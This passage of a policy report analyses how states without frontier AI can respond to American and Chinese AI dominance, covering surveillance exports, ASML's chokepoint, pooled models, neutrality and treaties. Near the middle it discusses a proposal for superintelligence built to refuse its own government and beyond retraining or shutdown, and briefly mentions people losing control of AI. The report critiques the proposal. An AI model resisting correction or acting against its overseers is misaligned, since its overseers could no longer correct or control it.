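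Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest, but not similarly more of other advanced technology. Their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. The surveillance AI may have contributed to this, but a government that bought it for a planned crackdown might have weakened the courts without it. Mature democracies that imported Chinese systems showed no decline in the quality of their elections.

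Unver and Ertan, in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2021), found that the United States and China both sold AI to democracies and autocracies, and that more countries imported it from the United States than from China. But in a 2024 article for the Taipei Times, Beraja and his co-authors counted 83 countries that bought facial recognition from China and 57 that bought it from the United States.

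Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Unver and Ertan examined high-technology AI products, while Beraja and his co-authors examined facial recognition, in which China is particularly strong. American companies might also be less willing to announce sales to repressive governments, which would make those sales look rarer than they are. But Chinese exports still stood out when Beraja and his co-authors excluded the United States from the comparison.

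Democracies also supply surveillance technology. *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) lists Israel, Japan, South Korea and several European countries among those active in the field, and notes that American companies provide much of the underlying hardware. A Chinese lead would probably make it easier for a frightened government to watch its citizens, but an American lead would not prevent it. The buyer's own courts and elections seem to matter more than which country supplies the technology.

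### Which states should care most

Whether the leader is a democracy matters most to the democracies near China. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines are within reach of Chinese forces, and because democracies rarely fight each other, they have some reason to expect better treatment from the United States than from China.

For China's neighbours, it is hard to separate the effect of China's form of government from that of its location and territorial claims. A democratic China might still claim Taiwan. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 although both had communist governments, so sharing a form of government with the leader would not make Vietnam feel safe. A neighbour of the leader should give more weight to territorial disputes than to whether the leader is a democracy.

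A state far from the leading AI powers is in less danger of invasion, but it can still depend on them for AI. Brazil is far from China and has no territorial dispute with China or the United States, so it has less military reason to choose between them. Either could still cut off Brazil's AI services or read its messages, so Brazil should care more about whether it can replace those services than about whether the supplier is a democracy.

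America's treaty allies have a particular interest in the health of American democracy, because they have planned their defence around promises that must hold under many presidents. Denmark or Japan would have good reason to worry if Congress and the courts could no longer restrain a president's use of advanced AI.

Autocratic governments may prefer that the leading state also be an autocracy. The tendency of democracies not to fight each other doesn't protect them, and some may want a leader that sells them surveillance technology without asking for political reform. The Gulf monarchies rely on American protection, but their security rests on shared interests rather than shared institutions.

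Weak democracies face the greatest domestic risk. A government that fears being ousted could use imported AI to stay in power, whoever built it, and the opposition might be less safe even if the country faced no foreign threat.

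## What states without frontier AI can do

Brazil, Kenya and the Netherlands can choose how much they rely on whichever country leads in AI and what they could offer or withhold in return, though they cannot choose which country leads. The best choice depends on how the technology develops, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reduce this uncertainty to two variables. One is how fast frontier AI improves. The other is the "frontier premium", their term for how much better the top systems are than free or cheap substitutes.

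### Speed and the frontier premium

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete in half of their attempts, measured in the hours a person would need. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months. Open-weight models reach the same length about 4.4 months later.

If open models lag closed ones by m months, and the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every d months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(m/d) times as long as open ones can. Mozilla's figures give a ratio of about 1.7. If the length doubled every two months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 4.6. Fast progress therefore tends to raise the premium even when cheap models are no further behind in months. Winter-Levy and his co-authors accept that their variables are partly linked, and that the world may move from one combination to another.

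Their Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. The names of their other three scenarios fit the remaining combinations like this:

| | Large premium | Small premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

A country may need frontier AI for some tasks but not others. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the American price. But US government tests found that Chinese models trail American ones by much more in hacking than in mathematics. A ministry might therefore draft its letters with a cheap model and still need the best one to defend its network. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that attackers will get nearly the best AI by stealing it, breaking its safeguards or using open models, so a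 country that defends itself with something weaker will be less secure.

American policy could widen the gap between closed frontier models and the cheaper open-weight models available to other states. Anthropic, which sells closed models and would gain from a wider gap, argues that stopping chip smuggling and distillation might lock in an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so they would fall behind too.

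A small premium would help buyers but might not let new countries become producers. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures by whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to make them. In one of its four scenarios, AI resembles crude oil, in that models are much the same but only giant companies can afford to make them.

### What to do in each world

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds advanced AI that others can't easily copy. Huge amounts of computing power drive the gains, the laboratories learn to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict access, as it did in June 2026. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best option for some middle powers is a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that would make the United States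 reluctant to cut them off.

If progress is fast but the premium is small, nobody can easily withhold AI, and a country's main danger is adapting too slowly. Foreign competitors and criminals get the same cheap models as everyone else. Within a few years, a government would have to change how its companies, schools and ministries work. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview recorded in June 2026, Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, recommends flexible labour markets to help with this. If workers can't move to the tasks that people still do better than AI, he argues, their companies lose to almost fully automated ones and the jobs disappear anyway. He would also subsidise junior jobs so that young people can learn a trade while it changes.

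If AI progresses slowly but the strongest models have a large advantage over weaker ones, the leading state has time to decide who gets access to which models. Close allies might get the strongest models, other states a weaker version, and rivals nothing. The list of approved organisations in June was a small example of this. A middle power can prepare by guarding its data centres, enforcing export controls and showing that it won't let model weights leak. It also has time to negotiate terms of access before its economy depends on the models.

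In Adopt for Advantage, the mildest of the four worlds, good models are cheap and improve slowly, so most of the gains go to whoever uses them well, as one would expect from Jeffrey Ding's history of earlier technologies. A country can watch what works elsewhere and copy it.

Governments don't know which future they will face, so Winter-Levy and his co-authors look for strategies that work in several. They think controlling a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Waiting for certainty is risky. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, when nobody could know how important they would become.

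### Building, pooling and adopting

A state can get its own model quite cheaply if it accepts one below the frontier. According to a contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report, Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model, reasoning that sovereignty means owning the layer that adapts a model to local needs. Switzerland went further, with a public consortium training a model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and training code. Both countries can keep running their models without a foreign company's permission, but they still need foreign chips, and their models lack the capabilities that only the best ones have.

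Matching the frontier would cost far more. Leicht estimates that the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea would together need to spend $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is less than 0.5 per cent of their combined GDP. He expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a two-year delay would bring it to about $900 billion.

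Funding the project would probably be easier than securing the American technology it needs. It would require about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which the United States could refuse to export. It would also need American coding agents, at least until it had built its own. The United States could also impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. Leicht suggests that the group counter by threatening to withhold its own semiconductor equipment and memory chips. He still doubts that the project will happen, because no finance ministry wants to borrow for a venture with no obvious customers.

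The members might not stay together either. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to be tempted by separate deals with Washington. If each of the seven members had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all of them stayed for four years would be about 5%. The project would need to be able to continue after losing a member or two.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a cheaper project, a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier. It would give buyers another option and so limit what the leaders could charge. The project looks redundant as long as China gives good models away, but it would be worth much more if Beijing decided that publishing powerful models had become too dangerous. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also calls for countries to develop advanced AI together.

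States without frontier AI can cooperate without building a joint model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice between the two. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours partnerships in which each member contributes what it already does well. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier cyber crises. Sharing warnings and repairs requires much less trust than sharing a $500 billion budget, so it is a sensible place to start.

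The columnist Gideon Rachman is more doubtful, arguing in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. This is a serious objection to any plan that needs middle powers to defy Washington, because the states with the most to contribute, such as Japan and South Korea, also rely on the United States for defence. It is a weaker objection to modest cooperation that Washington has no reason to oppose.

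*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should compete at adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies, where they could even lead, rather than at building it. Adoption costs less than building models and produces benefits sooner. But it works only while somebody supplies the models, and a cut-off would do more harm to a country that has rebuilt its hospitals around one supplier. Ministries can reduce the risk by testing a second model in advance and keeping their data in a form that it can use.

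### How much power a chokepoint gives

The Netherlands has about the best chokepoint a middle power could have. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. ASML, founded in 1984, took decades to reach this position. Government subsidies paid for around half of its research in the early years, and developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars.

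Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests whether this gives the Dutch government any power over Washington. Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China an older type of ASML machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light.

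At first the Dutch seemed to bargain well. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales to China, and an American official publicly called this a "down payment". The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but Dutch controls came only in June, and ASML kept shipping under licence for months afterwards. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

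The interviews are less flattering to the Netherlands. The two sides had agreed the slow timetable in advance, and the Netherlands revoked licences in January 2024 after American complaints. In October 2023 the United States had also extended its own controls to some less advanced Dutch machines. It could do this because ASML depends on American technology, such as the light source for its EUV machines, which comes from San Diego. Washington could have acted more forcefully from the start, but former officials said it held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

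Dylan concludes that a middle power needs three things before a chokepoint gives it real leverage:

- The leading state can't easily replace what it supplies.
- A cut-off would cost the leading state more than it would cost the middle power.
- The middle power can survive retaliation, including in other areas such as finance or defence.

The Netherlands meets only the first condition clearly. Stopping deliveries would hurt American chip supplies, but it would also wreck ASML's business.

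This is one case, and the Dutch never made the threat. The American officials served a president who wanted good relations with allies, so their account doesn't show how a Dutch refusal would have worked against a harsher president. But the case comes from an actual negotiation, and it weakens the claim that holding a chokepoint is enough. Winter-Levy and his co-authors could reply that ASML remains valuable even if the Dutch can't use it to compel anyone, because it brings in money and gives Washington a reason to keep the Netherlands prosperous and friendly.

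Several suppliers acting together would be harder to coerce. ASML's EUV machines use mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, while South Korea makes the memory and Taiwan makes the finished chips. A threat to restrict exports is most useful if a government never has to carry it out, because restrictions push the customer to look for substitutes, as South Korea did after Japan restricted its access to chipmaking chemicals in 2019.

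A state without a chokepoint can try to create one. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests concentrating resources on one segment of the supply chain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* says that a state that tries to make everything at home has fewer chances to become important to others. Leicht also sees opportunities in the work needed to turn an AI's output into a product. If an AI designs a drug, for example, people still have to run the trials and build the factory. He warns governments against selling such factories to foreign investors too cheaply.

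### Bargaining for guaranteed access

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence first. Its plan for middle powers relies on the United States needing allies to beat China. These countries would support Washington and, in return, insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

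States without frontier AI could make it harder for the United States to abandon them by hosting data centres, using a great deal of American AI and investing in the companies that make it. Leicht suggests signing such deals directly with the companies. If Washington tried to cut off a country that hosted billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic's computers, Anthropic would have a strong reason to lobby against the move.

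The export order in June suggests a limit to what hosting data centres can achieve. It applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a data centre in Rotterdam would not have kept Fable 5 running for the Dutch. It would only have given Anthropic another reason to object to the order. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She argues that Europe would be giving American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and tying its industry to them, which would leave Europe more dependent than before. Her criticism is strongest when the promise of access is vague. A contract that required equal access and let the host take over the computing capacity if the company broke the terms would be a better bargain.

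Forethought suggests that US allies treat Chinese AI as a fallback, because a buyer with an alternative can refuse a bad offer more easily. Suppose American AI is worth 100 to an ally and its next-best option is worth 20. If the ally lost access to American AI, it would lose 80. If it could use a Chinese model worth 70 instead, it would lose only 30. Forethought even suggests that allies threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, though it admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable.

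The threat is hardly believable from Taiwan or Japan, because they need protection from China. It is more believable from the Netherlands, but the United States could use its control over American parts to block the sales. Running a Chinese open-weight model as a backup is much less provocative and provides some of the same benefit.

The plan's later steps are more radical. To deter the United States from withdrawing access, allies might demand that it agree to give them a means of destroying American data centres if it did so. Forethought's last resort is to have superintelligence designed to refuse to help the United States crush other countries, while leaving the United States free to grow as rich as it liked.

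An AI's refusal would bind the American government only if the government could never retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off. The government would in effect be giving up military power to a machine permanently, and other countries would have no obvious way to check that it had. Forethought acknowledges both problems and suggests smaller demands in the meantime, such as openness about the rules set for the government's AI models and a requirement that military AI obey international law. Allies would have to press for these early, while they still have something to offer.

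### Staying neutral

Whether a country can stay neutral depends largely on how the leading powers, the United States and China, treat AI. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) considers three cases. If the two powers treat AI like oil, they want customers, so a neutral country with money can buy from both. If they treat it as a weapon, they share it only with trusted partners, and a middle power has to pick a patron or make do with old models. Leicht finds the mixed case hardest, in which the United States guards its best models while China sells slightly worse ones cheaply. A country that chose China could regret it if a later American model turned out to be essential for defence.

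*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) adds that neutrality is harder than it was in the Cold War, because countries are now tied to both powers through trade, technology and finance. Those ties also mean that either power would hurt itself by demanding a complete break. Another Chatham House paper predicts a more fragmented AI industry that one or two countries would struggle to dominate. Neutral buyers would benefit from such a market.

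The table compares the main strategies, including the international limits discussed below. The costs and times are rough judgements, except for the figures from Leicht.

| Strategy | Cost | Time needed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sovereign model** | Low if adapted from an open model | Months to a few years | It falls too far behind |
| **Pooled frontier model** | About $500 billion | Four years | Members leave, or Washington withholds chips |
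| **Chokepoint** | Billions in research | Decades | The leader retaliates or finds a substitute |
| **Fast adoption** | Training and reorganisation | Years, with early gains | The supplier cuts access |
| **Guaranteed access** | Land, energy and political support | Months to years | The leader breaks its promise |
| **Neutrality** | Little money, but weaker access | Little | One power demands a choice |
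| **International limits** | Low at first, high if sanctions begin | Years | A leading power refuses or cheats |

### A model in which middle powers have no control

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is much more pessimistic about all of these strategies. It considers what happens if AI progress is fast and no international agreement stops dangerous development. In that case, the superpowers race to build superintelligence, and either one of them dominates the world, a state that is losing starts a war, or people lose control of the AI.

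Middle powers can only choose a patron and hope, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager" in the model. For this to work, the patron must win the AI race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's independence. If the patron had a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of succeeding at each later step, given success at the earlier ones, the strategy would work about 31% of the time.

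The model assumes that there is no agreement and that middle powers can neither compete with the superpowers nor deter them. Otherwise it follows the familiar argument for dominance, in which AI takes over AI research, the leader's advantage can then only grow, and that advantage becomes overwhelming military power.

Much depends on whether the lead really would keep growing. Suppose that better AI would widen the leader's lead by 50% a year, but that each year rivals then close part of it by copying. If r is the yearly widening and c the share that copying closes, the lead is multiplied each year by

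(1 + r)(1 − c).

The table starts with a lead of seven months, about the present American lead over China.

| Share of the lead closed by copying each year | Lead after five years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 53 months |
| 20% | 17 months |
| 40% | 4 months |

The lead grows without limit only if copying closes less than a third of it each year. Secrecy and better protection against distillation would lower that share, and Leicht expects both. China's record since 2023 suggests that copying has been effective so far, though people were still doing some of the research then. RAND has modelled competing blocs by their technology, how widely they use it, and their hardware and capital. In its model, the blocs converge under some conditions and the gap becomes permanent under others. Wide use of AI can also contribute to a permanent gap, which gives middle powers another reason to adopt it early.

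James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would let a state overpower a rival with a big nuclear arsenal. The 2025 model gives little weight to British and French nuclear weapons, on the grounds that a threat to use them against an AI project would be "exceedingly shaky", because nobody could say exactly what would trigger it and there would be no smaller step to take first. This is a good objection to using nuclear threats to stop AI development, but it is less convincing against using them to prevent an invasion, which is much easier to recognise.

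*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives no clear forecast for the case where AI stops improving before it can automate research. It still warns that middle powers could lose diplomatic influence if foreign companies automated much of their economies. But those governments could regulate the companies, tax them or switch to others, so their security would not depend entirely on a superpower's goodwill.

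The model rules out an agreement from the start, so it can't show that middle powers would fail to get one. The paper presents the bleak result as an argument for seeking an agreement.

### Seeking limits

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the same team, proposes a treaty that middle powers could begin without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. The EU and India together would just about meet both thresholds, with the EU providing most of the output and India most of the people. Until then, no country would have to face the consequences of confronting a superpower.

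Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on AI research, the members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, which would amount to treating an AI project as grounds for preventive attack.

Acting together is meant to stop a superpower from punishing one member at a time. But Washington could still offer India or Germany a private deal, and the treaty's members would have to give up American AI services just as those services were becoming more useful. A country can't easily combine this strategy with guaranteed access or fast adoption. According to the proposal itself, sanctions may also fail if a superpower believes total victory is a few years away. The treaty would have the best chance early,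 when the danger is hardest to prove.

Britain is trying a gentler approach that includes the leading powers. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

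The United States, China, India and the EU all belong to the G20, so Britain would not have to build a coalition from nothing. However, the G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States and China could weaken anything they dislike. The compact's four subjects do not include a limit on how capable a model may become. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain can't yet point to its own rules as an example.

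Disclosure may be the part of the compact most useful to third states. A duty to tell other governments about serious risks would have helped the countries that learned of the December cryptographic weaknesses from press releases. A clear test of the compact will be whether it specifies who must be told and how soon, and allows inspectors independent of the developer's government to check compliance.

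### The Netherlands and Kenya

The four worlds would affect the Netherlands and Kenya quite differently. The table gives a reasonable priority for each country.

| | The Netherlands | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| **Chokepoint World** | Coordinate with other chip suppliers and ask for access in return | Negotiate through a larger group and keep essential services on local copies of open models |
| **Transform or Die** | Retrain workers and automate companies quickly | Protect young workers whose online jobs AI can do, and improve power and internet supply |
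| **Tiered Access** | Qualify for the top tier, preferably through the EU | Play suppliers off against each other and avoid exclusive contracts |
| **Adopt for Advantage** | Use AI across existing industry | Adapt cheap models to local languages, farming and health care |

In Chokepoint World, ASML and American control over its parts would both matter more than ever. The Netherlands alone fails two of Dylan's conditions, but the EU could help with both. American retaliation against one member would disrupt trade with the whole bloc, and German suppliers could refuse to help build a substitute for ASML. The Dutch would still be unwise to threaten to halt all deliveries. It would be safer to ask for a written guarantee of access to AI in return for reliable deliveries, while the United States still needs them.

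If the premium is small, the Netherlands would need less from Washington and would face much the same task as other rich countries. ASML would probably still do well, since cheap models also run on chips. Its success could even mislead the government, because one thriving exporter is weak evidence that hospitals and small companies are using AI effectively.

The American AI industry does not depend on any Kenyan company. Kenya could offer sites and geothermal power for data centres, but many other countries can also offer land and electricity. It therefore has the most influence over a powerful AI supplier when it acts through a group such as the African Union, which has a seat in the G20 and could press for disclosure rules in the Manchester Compact.

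Fast AI progress could hurt Kenya even if it kept its access to AI. Developing countries have hoped to move workers into skilled digital jobs, and Leicht points out that AI may disrupt those jobs. A cheap model can help a Nairobi software company win foreign customers, but it can also let those customers do the work themselves.

Slow progress and a small premium would suit Kenya best. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, finds that African developers choose models based on affordability, availability, and how much control they keep. She thinks Washington is so focused on reaching the frontier before China that it is missing the race to spread AI. Kenyan buyers can use the competition between the two countries to get better terms.

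Some of the most useful AI in East Africa needs no foreign supplier once it is installed. Mozilla describes farmers there who get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so it works without a signal. It would keep working even if a company in California built a better model or the US government restricted exports.
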